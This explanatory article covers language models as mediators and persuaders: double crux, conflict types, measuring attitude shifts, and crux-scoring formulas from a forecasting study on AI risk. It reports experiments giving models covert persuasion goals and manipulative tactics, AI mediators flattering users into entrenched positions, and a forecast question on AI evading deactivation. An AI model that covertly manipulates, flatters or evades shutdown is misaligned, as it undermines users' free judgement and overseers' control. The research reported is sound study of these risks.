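# Language models as mediators of disagreement and as persuaders

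## Cruxes, belief change, and how mediation differs from persuasion

A mediator helps the parties to a disagreement understand and resolve it without arguing for either side, whereas a persuader tries to convince someone of a position chosen beforehand. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can do either, and sometimes a few lines of instructions that the user never sees determine which one they do. Research on both uses a small set of terms to describe what a disagreement rests on and how to measure whether anyone has changed their mind.

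Suppose two colleagues, Ruth and Daniel, disagree about whether their organisation should adopt a code of conduct, and repeating their reasons has not brought them closer to agreement. Ruth supports a code because she thinks clients like to see one and it improves the general culture. Daniel opposes it because he thinks a rule that people break without consequence is worse than no rule. Both assume that nobody in their office would enforce the code very strictly, but Ruth believes a code does some good even when nobody enforces it, and Daniel doesn't. If either of them changed their mind on that point, they would also change their mind about adopting the code.

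A crux is a belief that, if a person changed it, would change that person's conclusion in a disagreement. A double crux is a crux that both parties share while holding opposite views on it. The Center for Applied Rationality, which runs workshops on reasoning, developed a conversation method for finding double cruxes, and the method is also called double crux. In an example on LessWrong, a discussion site on similar subjects, two people disagree about whether a lake is safe for swimming. One believes there are crocodiles in it and the other believes there are none, and either would change their mind about the swim if they changed their mind about the crocodiles.

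Most of what people bring up in an argument is not a crux. If Ruth learned that clients never read codes of conduct, she would still want one. Daniel might well accept a code if he thought managers would enforce it, so his expectation of weak enforcement is a crux for him. But Ruth also expects weak enforcement, and because they agree on that point, it is not a double crux. Some conclusions have no single crux, as when a person may hold a view for six reasons and give it up only after losing four of them.

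In *Double Crux*, a chapter of the Center's handbook, Sabien counts the method as successful once both people agree on the same if-then statements, even if the argument is not settled. Ruth and Daniel would agree that the organisation should have an unenforced code if such codes improve behaviour, and should not have one if they don't. They could reach that agreement in an afternoon without knowing whether the codes work. That would leave a factual question about workplaces, which somebody could investigate.

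### Facts, values, interests and words

Investigation helps Ruth and Daniel because their crux is a matter of fact. Some disagreements that look just like theirs can't be resolved with evidence. Christopher Moore's textbook *The Mediation Process* sorts conflicts by cause because each cause calls for a different remedy. The University of Western Ontario's *Sources of Conflict* reproduces the list, which includes conflicts over data, values and interests, and notes that one dispute can belong to several categories.

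Conflicts over data are disagreements about facts. Teaching slides from the Southern Rural Development Center (2023) list causes such as missing information, wrong information, and different interpretations of the same information. The remedy is to agree on which data matter and how to collect them, or to ask an outside expert.

If Daniel instead thinks that an employer has no business telling adults how to behave, even if it works, the disagreement is about values, and a study showing that codes improve conduct would not change his mind. This belief may still be his crux, but nobody can settle it by looking up the answer. For such cases, Moore makes the more modest suggestion that the parties agree to disagree or look for a larger goal they both accept.

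Or suppose that Daniel would have to hear the complaints. He and Ruth could agree on every fact and share every value, and he would still oppose the code because he does not want the job. A trade, such as giving the complaints to somebody else, helps with this kind of conflict of interests. These conflicts are easy to misread because people seldom announce them. Daniel's doubts about unenforced codes, for example, might be sincere even though they also help him avoid the job.

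Moore's list omits disagreements about the meaning of words, which philosophers call verbal disputes. Chalmers's *Verbal Disputes* describes them as cases where the parties agree on the relevant facts and differ only over the language for describing them. In an example from the University of Hong Kong's *Verbal disputes*, two teachers disagree about who the best student is because one means the student with the highest average grade and the other means the student with the most A grades. Similarly, Ruth may have in mind a page of expectations while Daniel pictures a disciplinary procedure. The remedy is to define the terms, or to stop using the disputed word for a while and see whether any disagreement remains.

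Verbal agreement can mislead in the same way. Sabien retells a story about Sherman Kent, who worked at the CIA in the 1950s. Kent's analysts had all agreed to write "serious possibility" in a report, but he found that the odds they had in mind ranged from 20% to 80%.

Moore also lists relationship conflicts, which come from bad feeling and poor communication, and structural conflicts, which come from conditions such as unequal power. Both have more to do with how the parties relate to each other than with any claim they dispute, so searching for cruxes does little to resolve them.

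### Mediation, persuasion and manipulation

Human mediators have written rules. The *Model Standards of Conduct for Mediators* (2005), from the American Arbitration Association, American Bar Association and Association for Conflict Resolution, define mediation as an impartial third party helping people to communicate and negotiate, and promoting voluntary decisions by the parties. UNCITRAL, the United Nations body for trade law, specifies in its definition that the mediator has no authority to impose a solution. Under the American standards, a mediator may supply information only if qualified to give it and able to remain impartial while doing so.

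A mediator can be fair to both sides and still push them to settle, because the mediator may want an agreement whatever its terms. The standards forbid mediators to undermine the parties' free choice for the sake of a higher settlement rate, and they advise against any fee that depends on the result. A company that judges its mediation software by the number of disputes it closes has much the same incentive to push for settlement.

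Persuasion is an attempt to move someone towards a position that the persuader chose in advance. It can use any means, so a persuader can be honest, manipulative or a bit of both. Manipulation is influence that works by deceiving people or bypassing their reasoning, rather than by giving them reasons they can inspect. El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, similarly distinguish rational persuasion, which relies on relevant facts, sound reasons and trustworthy evidence, from manipulation, which exploits biases or misrepresents information. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, instead reserves "persuasion" for giving people reasons that they can inspect and reject, which excludes manipulation. This is a verbal dispute in the sense just described, and no finding about AI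 depends on it.

The distinction between reasons and manipulation matters more, and El-Sayed and colleagues concede that it is "hard to sustain in practice". Their example is a fitness coach who cites the proven health benefits of exercise and also shames the client about their body. Philosophers also disagree about what manipulation is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) groups most theories into three families, which define manipulation as bypassing reason, as trickery or as pressure. Each family misses something. For example, a teenager who openly nags a parent for a new phone isn't tricking anyone, but many people would call the nagging manipulative.

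Manipulation can also lead someone to a true belief. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, allows for this by separating harm in the process from harm in the outcome. If a chatbot frightens Daniel into accepting a code that turns out to serve him well, it has still bypassed his judgement.

### What a language model is

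A language model is a neural network, a very large set of simple computing units joined by connections of adjustable strength. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, describe how developers build one in stages. In pre-training, developers run enormous amounts of text through the network and adjust the connections until it predicts text well. The resulting model has absorbed a great deal of information but has no settled way of using it. Post-training then shapes how the model behaves. Developers may train it further on chosen examples, or have people rate its answers and reward the kinds they prefer. Prompting changes behaviour without changing the model itself. The company that runs a chatbot can steer a conversation by placing written instructions, called a system prompt, before everything the user types. Akbulut and colleagues used system prompts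 to create their experimental conditions. In one, the model had a covert goal and instructions to use particular manipulative tactics. In another, it had a covert goal but was given no such tactics and was instructed not to deceive.

### Choosing which facts to mention

Lies and threats are fairly easy to recognise. Omission is a harder problem, because any answer leaves most things out. Suppose Daniel asks a chatbot whether codes of conduct work, and forty findings bear on the question, but the reply has room for only four. Even if all four are true, relevant and fairly reported, the choice of those four may decide what Daniel believes.

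Breakey (2023), in *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?*, examines the human version of this. Anna and Bob are discussing abortion. Anna is firmly pro-choice, and she knows certain facts about fetal development that Bob would probably count against her position. She thinks that he would be wrong to do so, and so she keeps quiet about them. Breakey calls this rational manipulation, and it has five conditions:

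1. The persuader aims to convince the other person of a thesis.
2. The persuader sincerely holds the thesis to be true and justified.
3. The persuader knows of accurate information that the other person might take as important evidence against it.
4. The persuader deliberately leaves that information out, for fear that it will mislead.
5. The other person has no compelling reason to expect the omission.

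Everything Anna tells Bob is true, and she argues for what she believes. Breakey still concludes that she wrongs Bob, because he would want to judge on all the evidence he considers relevant and has not agreed to let her filter it. Her strategy also works only while he does not know about it.

Breakey allows some excuses for leaving things out, and they apply unevenly to chatbots. One is shortage of time, since a speaker with two minutes may lead with the strongest points and skip the objections. This excuse weakens as a conversation goes on, and users can talk to a chatbot for as long as they like. Another is that the listener knows what to expect, as when a salesperson doesn't volunteer the case for a rival product. By that standard, a chatbot that introduces itself as a campaign's advocate may omit points that a chatbot presented as a mediator must include.

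The conditions about sincerity and deliberate omission are harder to apply to language models, because they presuppose a persuader with beliefs and purposes. A model may omit a finding because of an operator's instruction or an unintended bias in the training data. El-Sayed and colleagues avoid this problem by defining manipulative outputs by how they are likely to influence people, without reference to anyone's intent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a related proposal by the philosopher Michael Klenk, who treats manipulation as a kind of negligence in which the influencer disregards whether the method reveals any real reasons to the person influenced. That seems to better fit a company that trains a chatbot on approval ratings and never checks what the chatbot leaves out.

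*Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (2025) argues that full political neutrality is out of reach, for both theoretical and technical reasons, but that approximations are practical and worth having. Even if some slant is unavoidable, not every slant is acceptable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes this point with a crowded subway car, where passengers are bound to bump into one another, but a man on his way to a job interview still isn't entitled to shove a rival candidate out of the door. We can ask that a mediating tool give Ruth and Daniel the same four findings if they put the same question to it.

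### Measuring a change of mind

Experiments on belief change usually begin by asking people to rate, from 0 to 100, how far they agree with a statement such as "our organisation should adopt a code of conduct". Participants then talk to a chatbot and rate the statement again. The difference between the two ratings can't be attributed to persuasion alone, because people's answers drift when they see a question twice, and some participants give the answer they think the researchers want.

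Researchers therefore assign participants to groups at random, so that the groups are alike on average before anything happens. One group discusses the statement with the chatbot. The other has a control conversation, a chat of similar length on an unrelated topic, which exposes people to everything about taking part except the arguments. The attitude shift is the difference between the two groups' average changes, in percentage points:

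attitude shift = (after − before, topic group) − (after − before, control group)

If average agreement rises from 45 to 57 in the topic group and from 45 to 47 in the control group, the shift is 12 − 2 = 10 points.

The meaning of a measured persuasion effect depends on what the control group did. In the experiments by Akbulut and colleagues, the control group had no conversation and read information cards that themselves favoured one side. The difference between the groups therefore shows what a chat adds to one-sided reading, which is narrower than the full effect of the arguments. They call their measure "persuasive efficacy" and avoid the word "manipulative", because good reasons and tricks can change a rating in the same way. The scale also records only the conclusion, so if Ruth's support for the code falls from 80 to 70, we cannot tell whether she changed her mind about enforcement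 or just got tired of the subject.

Simon compares a shift of about 10 points to walking into a bar mildly opposed to beer, talking to the barman, and leaving lukewarm about beer but still preferring white wine. An average shift of 10 points could come from everyone moving 10 points, or from 20 people in 100 moving 50 points while the rest stay put. The number who cross the midpoint depends on where they began, so the average doesn't mean that one person in ten switched sides. Someone who moves from 45 to 55 now leans towards the code, but someone who moves from 20 to 30 still opposes it.

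## Drawing out each side's reasons and finding the crux

Ruth and Daniel's crux is easy to see because their story is only a few sentences long. In a longer argument, people mix the reasons that matter to them with reasons that only sound good, and they may not know which are which. Arguing to win makes this worse. Sabien describes people hiding their true crux in a list of eleven supporting points, hoping an opponent will waste time on the others.

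### The double crux procedure

In double crux, both people stop guessing at each other's reasons and volunteer their own. The Center for Applied Rationality taught it in five steps:

1. Find a disagreement. The two people may hold opposite beliefs, or one may think a claim 60% likely and the other 90%.
2. Make it specific. They define their terms and pick a test case, preferably one about an action. Instead of debating whether someone should be more outgoing, they might ask whether he should have said hello to Steve in the office yesterday.
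3. Look for double cruxes. Each person can list their own cruxes and compare lists, or they can search together by saying what would change their minds.
4. Check the candidate. Each person imagines that it is true, then that it is false, and watches for unspoken doubts about what would follow.
5. Repeat. The first crux often rests on another belief, and the pair keep going until they reach something they can investigate.

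Imagining the answer can reveal that a person doesn't accept the if-then statements the pair are trying to agree on. Daniel might say he would support a code if unenforced codes worked, then picture himself reading a convincing study and notice that he still doesn't want one. The pair then need to look for his other reason for opposing it.

In *Some things I think about Double Crux and related topics*, Eli Tyre, who taught at the Center, describes a variant for views that rest on many considerations. The pair write down all the considerations and discuss them one at a time. This needs a firm facilitator, because people jump between points unless they trust that someone has recorded the rest. Tyre also attributes about 60% of the method's power to being specific. If that is right, just asking people to say exactly what they mean would provide more than half of the method's benefit. But the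 figure is a teacher's impression, and Sabien's chapter describes the method as tentative and "yet to receive formal study".

Much of a facilitator's job is to keep asking whether believing a particular claim would change a person's mind, and a language model can ask this too. In an invented example from *The Basic Double Crux Pattern*, Alex has no objection to tea but admits that learning it causes cancer would change that, and the facilitator announces a double crux.

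### Language models as facilitators

Trained facilitators are hard to find outside rationality workshops, so a team at a 2023 residency programme built a chatbot to facilitate disagreements. *Announcing the Double Crux Bot* presents it as a test version running on OpenAI's GPT models. Two people started a session in the group chat services Slack or Discord by typing a command and their names. The bot's instructions explained what a crux is, and it helped the pair spell out their reasoning until they found one. It left any solution to them. Ruth and Daniel's dispute comes from the announcement, whose main example is a code of conduct.

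The makers recommended the bot for people building something together, such as colleagues choosing a venue or setting next year's goals. They thought it was less useful for conflicts of needs or interests, questions of personal ethics and values, and very technical or abstract topics. One reader thought the code-of-conduct example contradicted this advice. The makers answered that both colleagues in the example want a better workplace and differ only about how to get one. That is a fair answer, but users can't always tell beforehand which kind of disagreement they have. If Daniel's real objection is that he would have to handle the complaints, he and Ruth may find this out only by looking for the crux.

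The makers shut down the hosted bot in May 2025 but left the code public. In their announcement, they asked users for feedback and reported no test of whether the bot worked. Nobody seems to have published a trial in which people used an AI to find their cruxes, so the case for doing it rests on related studies and the plausibility of the designs.

*Hackathon categories*, a list of project ideas for a programming event about AI and reasoning, outlines a more elaborate design called the mutual dialogue explorer. The model would first interview Ruth and Daniel separately. It would then summarize where their views differ, propose explanations for the difference, and discard the implausible ones. One explanation might be that Ruth trusts managers to enforce the code. The model would discard this one because the interviews show that neither of them expects much enforcement. Another might be that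 they disagree about whether unenforced rules do any good.

The model would combine the remaining explanations with a summary of both views in a "Round 1 synthesis" and discuss it with each person separately. Daniel might agree with the synthesis but add that ignored rules make people cynical about all the other rules. A second synthesis would take this into account, and the process would continue. The document leaves open whether the synthesis would stop changing after two or three rounds. It suggests first testing the design on AI systems that role-play a disagreement, which is cheaper than recruiting people, but warns that they may imitate people badly.

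There is some evidence against relying on a capable model to guess the crux without interviewing anyone. *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (Reber, Reber and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can predict which questions will divide their own forecasts. For each of 59 college basketball games, a model read scouting reports and predicted which questions would divide its forecasts. It also wrote nine separate forecasts, and the researchers used a model to compare them in pairs and extract the questions on which they differed. For one game, the model predicted that its forecasts would divide over whether free throws would be decisive, but one question that did divide them was whether a team had forced 23 turnovers in an earlier match.

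The researchers then pooled the predicted and actual cruxes and grouped those that were much the same. Only 13% of the groups contained both kinds. Randomly shuffling the labels would have given 39%, so the predictions did worse than chance. Most of this gap disappeared when the model read one finished forecast before naming cruxes, although it still missed many of the actual ones.

Most of these tests used small models, and a person's reasons for a view are very different from a set of basketball forecasts. Still, if a model can't predict where its own reasoning will diverge, we have little reason to trust its guess about two people it has never talked to.

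### Separate interviews or a shared chat

Separate interviews make it easier to be candid. Daniel might tell a chatbot in private that he dreads handling complaints, which he would probably not say in front of Ruth. Neither of them has to respond to the other's tone, and both interviews can run at the same time. The risk is that the model drifts towards agreeing with whoever it is talking to, which is a form of sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear.

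In *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation*, Bergen and Kraus (2026) found signs of this problem. They had 38 students prepare for an imaginary dispute with roommates over chores, noise and guests. Each student talked for eight to ten minutes with either a professional mediator or an AI one. The AI estimated the students' preferences more accurately than the human mediators did, but 37% of its messages contained affirming content, compared with 19% of theirs. Afterwards, students who had talked to the AI rated the disputed issues 0.20 points more important than before on a five-point scale, while those who had talked to a human rated them 0.36 points less important. Bergen and Kraus suggest that the AI was entrenching people in their positions. If Ruth and Daniel both came out of their interviews more attached to their views, their disagreement would be harder to mediate.

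A second model already reviewed every message before the student saw it, but it rejected under 3% of them because no single message was very flattering and the problem lay in the conversation as a whole. Bergen and Kraus then told the AI to challenge vague answers and to ask how a roommate might see things, and made the reviewer stricter. With a new group of 22 students, affirming messages fell to 17%. However, students' trust in the mediator no longer rose by a statistically significant amount, so people may warm less to a less flattering interviewer. We can't tell from the study whether any of this affects the eventual agreement, because the roommates were fictional and nobody negotiated with them.

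In a shared chat, Ruth can see what the model tells Daniel, and either of them can correct a misreading at once. *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026) directly compared private and shared facilitation, though on a different kind of task. In the study, 138 groups of three people had to choose the best of three job candidates. Each member held some information that the others lacked, and the group could identify the best candidate only by combining it. Some groups shared one AI facilitator, while in others each member had a private one. The facilitator did not have the right answer. It summarised the discussion, prompted quiet members and argued for an alternative when everyone agreed too quickly.

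All three members chose the right candidate in 57% of groups with either kind of facilitator, and in 33% of groups without one. People rated the shared facilitator as more usable. Groups that had it also revealed more of their private information about the best candidate than groups with no facilitator, while the private facilitator had no clear effect on how much people revealed. But these participants shared a goal and earned a bonus for reaching it. People in a dispute may have good reasons to withhold information, so private interviews should help most there.

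Sway, a chat platform for students who disagree, combines personal coaches with a shared discussion guide, according to Carnegie Mellon, where its developers work. Heterodox Academy (2026), which promotes open debate in universities, reports that more than 11,000 students have used Sway and that the guide brings out their unstated assumptions. The accompanying figures compare students' opinions before and after a discussion, which on its own can't separate the guide's effect from the effect of talking to someone who disagrees.

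A sensible compromise for Ruth and Daniel would be for the model to interview them separately and then show them both the same synthesis. They could still speak privately, and the model could not give them different accounts of the dispute.

### Approving the summary and deciding when to stop

The best judge of a summary is the person whose view it describes. In CONSIDER, a prototype that helps people think through divisive moral questions, users confirm a summary of their position before the AI argues the opposite one (Hohnen-Ford, Chen and colleagues, 2026, *Can Generative AI help people navigate Radical Moral Disagreements?*). Bergen and Kraus's system instead sends its summary to a human mediator, though they acknowledge that it may misrepresent a party's interests. A mediator who wasn't in the conversation could easily miss such an error.

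Ruth and Daniel should therefore each approve the account of their own view, and both should approve the statement of what divides them. This gives each of them a veto. Daniel is entitled to remove the remark about complaints, but if he does, the synthesis will present the dispute as one of principle when it is partly about his workload. The model can encourage him to raise the subject himself, but it shouldn't disclose it for him.

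An obvious time to stop is when neither person wants further changes, but people also stop asking for changes when they are tired or polite, or when they have read the same sentence differently. *Illusion of Alignment* (2026) tests a way to check for false agreement, using pairs of AI agents planning a piece of software. Once the agents declare that they agree, each separately answers the same multiple-choice questions about the plan, and they then discuss any questions on which their answers differ. Ruth and Daniel could each say, without seeing the other's reply, whether the organisation should adopt a code if a good study found that unenforced codes change nothing. If Ruth says yes, they have not found her crux.

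A tool also needs to be able to stop without finding a crux, because a model instructed to produce one every time will do so even when none exists. Sabien counts a conversation as progress even if the pair run out of time before they reach a double crux, since they understand each other better than when they started.

### Disagreements in public texts

Many disagreements take place in articles, interviews and posts, between people who will never sit down with a mediator. In *Why They Disagree*, first posted in December 2025, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to map one of these disagreements, the argument about the risks of AI. They analyzed nearly 500 episodes of the *Lex Fridman Podcast*, a long-form interview show.

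Two models, DeepSeek and Claude, did each task independently. A third, GPT-4.1, checked both answers against the source material and made the final decision. The models summarised what each guest said about AI risk and then broke the summary into chains of reasoning, each made up of a conclusion and the premises that lead to it. They labelled every premise as a fact, a forecast, a causal claim, a definition or a value judgement. They also added premises that the argument needed but the speaker had left out. About three-quarters of the conclusions depended on at least one of these added premises. Speakers stated more than 90% of their factual premises openly but left more than 40% of their value judgements unstated.

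The researchers then paired optimistic chains with pessimistic ones. For each pair, the models judged whether one person could consistently hold both conclusions. If not, the models looked for contradictory premises. Finally, they separated root differences from those that would disappear if the speakers resolved a root difference.

One pair consisted of the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who thinks that people exaggerate the risk of catastrophe, and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who thinks that permanent control of superintelligent AI is impossible. The models found seven differences between them. Three were fundamental, and the other four followed from the first of these, which was whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up. The second was whether well-behaved AI systems could restrain rogue ones, and the third was whether past success with countermeasures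 is any guide to a disaster that allows no second chance. Neither man disputed that human extinction would be unacceptable.

The wider results were similar. In the debate about existential risk, causal claims and forecasts made up two-thirds of the root differences. Facts made up 39% of the premises but only 19% of the root differences. In the debate about jobs, forecasts made up nearly half of the root differences. The debate about AI companionship depended more on values and definitions, such as whether time with an artificial companion counts as human connection, although the sample was too small to establish this statistically. The models also classified only 26% of its opposing pairs as incompatible, compared with 82% for existential risk.

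If people keep quiet about their values, an analysis of what they say will undercount moral conflict. Koçak and colleagues reply that their method recovers unstated value judgements, and that a separate project, in which opposing experts talked for months, also traced the disagreement mainly to forecasts and causal models. The second reply is stronger, because the first depends on the models inferring the right values.

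Root differences are only candidates for cruxes. LeCun reaches his conclusion by three parallel routes, so he could abandon a premise on one of them and still hold the same view. Someone would have to ask him whether he would. Two doctoral students accepted 196 of 200 extracted chains without reservation, but they checked the chains against the models' summaries, and the speakers took no part.

Talk to the City, a tool that turns large numbers of interviews or survey answers into a report, uses a simpler method. In the prototype that *Finding cruxes in T3C* describes, a language model receives everyone's claims about a topic and writes one new statement that would split the speakers as evenly as possible. It then sorts the speakers into those who would agree and those who would disagree, and explains why. This method finds controversial statements, which may not be cruxes. The staff in Ruth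 and Daniel's office might divide evenly over whether a code should cover clothing, even if the answer would not change anybody's view about having a code.

The prototype also compares these statements in pairs to find the greatest controversy. For each speaker, a pair scores 1 if the speaker accepts one statement and rejects the other, 0 if the speaker accepts both or rejects both, and 0.5 if either opinion is unknown. Oddly, a pair that nobody has discussed gets half the maximum score, and a pair of opposites, such as "AI is mostly beneficial" and "AI is mostly harmful", can get the full score even though both statements answer the same question.

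### Arguments not made in good faith

*Hackathon categories* points out a further problem with public texts, which is that people sometimes argue for a claim because it would be convenient if others believed it. A company might cite a safety test to defend a product, then keep defending the product after the test turns out to be flawed. Koçak and colleagues assume that speakers intend their arguments to be coherent, but not that they are honest. Their chains therefore show what a public case depends on, which may differ from what the speaker's own opinion depends on. That still helps a reader or policymaker decide whether to accept the case.

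Sabien recommends assuming good faith unless there is clear and specific evidence against it, and compares this to guessing the color of marbles drawn from a bag in which 70% are black. Someone who guesses black every time will be wrong 30% of the time, and mixing in some guesses of white only adds errors. The argument works if most people are sincere and if wrongly trusting someone does about as much harm as wrongly distrusting them. Those assumptions seem reasonable for two colleagues but less so for paid advocates, who may be sincere less often and do more harm when wrongly trusted.

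### Signs of failure

The clearest sign that the search has gone wrong is a party's rejection of the summary. The model should go back to that person's own words instead of defending its version. Acceptance is weaker evidence that the summary is accurate, because people may approve a fluent paragraph that only roughly matches what they think.

Another sign is a "crux" that restates the conclusion. Telling Ruth and Daniel that they disagree about whether a code would be good for the organisation doesn't help them, even though each would change sides if they changed their mind about it. Talk to the City's prototype made this mistake with a set of essays about AI. One of its statements was that the potential benefits of AI development outweigh its existential risks, which was roughly the original disagreement. A useful crux is narrower than the original question and gives people something new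 to examine. The numerical tests in the next section can help show whether it also matters to the conclusion.

The hardest failure to notice is when a model supplies reasons that nobody gave. The same prototype listed the AI researcher Katja Grace as believing that work on AI capabilities is crucial for learning how to make AI safe. The claim appears in her essay, but in a list of other people's opinions that she was responding to. The developers found the error by tracing the claim to the original quotation.

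In a live conversation, a person can also adopt a reason that the model invented. If the model asks Daniel whether he is worried about lawsuits, he may decide that he is. A mediator can reduce this risk by asking open questions first, linking each reason in the summary to something the person said, and marking anything else as a guess for that person to confirm or delete.

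## Checking that a proposed crux is a real one

In the double crux procedure, each person tests a candidate crux by imagining the answer and noticing whether their view changes. Even people who do this honestly can overrate the crux, because "it would change my mind" can mean anything from a slight doubt to a full reversal. The test is stricter if each person gives four probabilities: how likely the main claim is, how likely the answer to the crux question is to be yes, and how likely the main claim would be after a yes and after a no.

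Suppose Ann and Ben disagree about whether a new café will still be open in two years. Question C is whether the empty office block opposite will fill with tenants. Question D is whether coffee beans will get cheaper.

| | Ann | Ben | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Café survives, as things stand | 60% | 20% | 40 |
| Answer to C is yes | 80% | 10% | |
| Café survives if C is yes | 70% | 65% | 5 |
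| Café survives if C is no | 20% | 15% | 5 |
| Answer to D is yes | 50% | 50% | |
| Café survives if D is yes | 65% | 25% | 40 |
| Café survives if D is no | 55% | 15% | 40 |

Either answer to C would cut the gap between the two forecasts from 40 points to 5, while either answer to D would shift both forecasts a little but leave the gap at 40.

Each person's numbers also have to fit together. Ann gives C an 80% chance, and 80% of 70 plus 20% of 20 is 60, which matches her overall forecast. If the sum had come to 45, she would have had to revise something, and the facilitator would know that she hadn't yet thought the question through.

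### Value of information

The value of information is how much a person expects the answer to a question to change their probability for the main claim. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues (2024), in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, give a formula for it. Their report comes from the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions. If U is the main claim and C the candidate crux, then

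VOI = P(C) × KL(P(U if C), P(U)) + P(not C) × KL(P(U if not C), P(U))

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far a new probability a is from an old one b:

KL(a, b) = a × log(a / b) + (1 − a) × log((1 − a) / (1 − b))

Suppose we score forecasters by the logarithm of the probability they gave to whatever happened. If a is right, KL(a, b) is the average improvement in score from forecasting a instead of b. The institute's figures use base-10 logarithms.

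For Ann, a yes to C is worth 0.0094 and a no is worth 0.1454. Weighting these by 80% and 20% gives a value of information of 0.037, most of which comes from the no, the answer she doesn't expect. For Ben, the value of information for C is 0.024. For question D, it is only 0.002 for Ann and 0.003 for Ben.

These numbers mean little on their own, so Rosenberg and colleagues divide each person's number by the largest value possible for that person, which is the value of learning whether the main claim is true. Question C gives Ann 13% of her maximum and Ben 11% of his. Question D gives them about 1% and 2%.

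Weighting by probability matters most for dramatic events. In the institute's study of AI risk, the median sceptic put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 0.1%. That figure would rise to 1.3% if AI killed large numbers of people in two separate and escalating events by 2030. But the sceptics gave such events only about a 0.2% chance, so the question had a low value of information. Rosenberg and colleagues call these events red flags and list them separately. They published a later version of the study, *Belief Updating in AI-Risk Debates*, in *Risk Analysis* in 2025. According to *CruxBench* (Dai, Piao and colleagues, 2026), that version criticises measures based on likelihood ratios because they ignore how probable the crux is.

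People who are nearly certain can't expect to learn much from any question. Someone who gives a claim a 0.1% probability can't consistently expect more than a 10% chance of ever raising it to 1%, because a greater chance would already put their forecast above 0.1%.

### Value of discrimination

A question can teach both people a great deal and leave them as far apart as before. The value of discrimination therefore measures how much the answer should narrow the gap between them. The institute first defines the disagreement between two probabilities a and b as

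D = KL(a, b) + KL(b, a)

This is what the first person would gain by adopting the second person's view if the second is right, plus what the second would gain in the opposite case. The value of discrimination is the disagreement now minus the disagreement expected after the answer:

VOD = D now − [q × D if C + (1 − q) × D if not C]

Here q is a compromise between the two people's probabilities for C. The institute converts both probabilities to odds, multiplies the odds together and takes the square root. Ann's odds on C are 4 to 1 and Ben's are 1 to 9, so the compromise is 2 to 3, or 40%.

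Ann and Ben's disagreement is now 0.311. It would fall to 0.005 after a yes to C and to 0.008 after a no, so C's value of discrimination is 0.305, or 98% of their disagreement. The value for question D is −0.006. It is negative because the gap stays at exactly 40 points, but a logarithmic measure counts the same gap as slightly larger when one of the probabilities is close to zero.

Question D could not have done better, because Ann and Ben both give it a 50% probability. Each person's present forecast is therefore the simple average of their two conditional forecasts, so the gap between Ann and Ben today must equal the average of the two later gaps. Whenever two people give a question the same probability, its value of discrimination is zero or less. This is the numerical version of the rule that excluded enforcement as a double crux for Ruth and Daniel.

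Neither score shows when a crux merely restates the conclusion. If Ann and Ben chose "will the café survive?" as their crux, it would get the maximum on both.

### An eight-week test on the risk from AI

Rosenberg and colleagues used these measures on people who disagreed about whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse that humanity never recovers from. In April and May 2023 they brought together 22 participants. Half were sceptics, including nine superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. The other half were AI safety researchers and generalists concerned about the risk.

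The format was an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents try to agree on what evidence would change each of their minds. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on it over eight weeks, and the median concerned participant spent 31. They argued on a forum and met in pairs on video calls, where they summarised each other's views before looking for cruxes. They and the organisers produced about 250 ideas. The organisers turned the best ones into precise questions, nearly all about events before 2030, and collected ten-minute forecasts on 33 of them and hour-long forecasts on four.

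The two groups barely converged. The sceptics' median forecast rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned participants' median fell from 25% to 20%. Most participants revised their forecasts, but five sceptics raised theirs and four lowered theirs. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them. Three of those six credited the reaction of policymakers and the public to AI that spring, just after the release of GPT-4, so part of the shift came from outside events. Misunderstanding doesn't seem to be the main obstacle to agreement, since each side could list the other's best arguments in much the same terms as that side did.

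Other adversarial collaborations have had mixed results. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars who had taken part in one. About 34% described some change of belief, 24% described none, and the remaining 41% or so said it was complicated.

The best crux in the AI study was whether METR (an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities) or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that AI models can copy themselves, acquire resources and evade deactivation. This was the strongest crux for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of a sceptic and a concerned participant. For the median pair, it would remove about 5% of the disagreement.

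The forecasts of that pair, given the pseudonyms Blake and Yael, show why the figure is so low. Blake started at 0.2% and Yael at 22.9%. If the answer is yes, Yael would rise to 30.5% while Blake would barely move, so the gap would widen to about 30 points. If the answer is no, Yael would fall to 19.4% and the gap would narrow to about 19. Their compromise probability for a yes is 22%, so the gap is more likely to narrow. Rosenberg and colleagues apply the 5% to the original gap of 22.7 points and get an expected gap of 21.5. Averaging the two later gaps directly gives 21.7. By either calculation, one of the best questions from two months of work would be expected to narrow the gap by about one percentage point.

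Among questions that would resolve by 2030, the most informative for each group was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The sceptics would respond most to superforecasters raising their estimates, and the concerned group to at least three of five named safety researchers halving theirs. The report suggests that people treat a trusted peer's change of mind as a sign of important new evidence. That is reasonable, but the crux is frustrating because it doesn't identify the evidence. A mediator should ask what might persuade those peers.

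The question about safety researchers also had the worst value of discrimination, at −10% for the median pair, which exposes a weakness in the measure. Riley, who was concerned, gave catastrophe a 30% chance, which would fall to 15% if the researchers halved their estimates and rise to about 34% if they didn't. Claire, a sceptic, would stay at practically zero either way. Riley gave the researchers a 20% chance of changing their minds, which would leave the expected gap at 30 points. But Claire gave it 1%, so the formula uses a compromise of 5%, and the expected gap rises to 33 points. The question looks divisive largely because of how the formula averages their probabilities, so the conditional forecasts are worth checking as well as the score.

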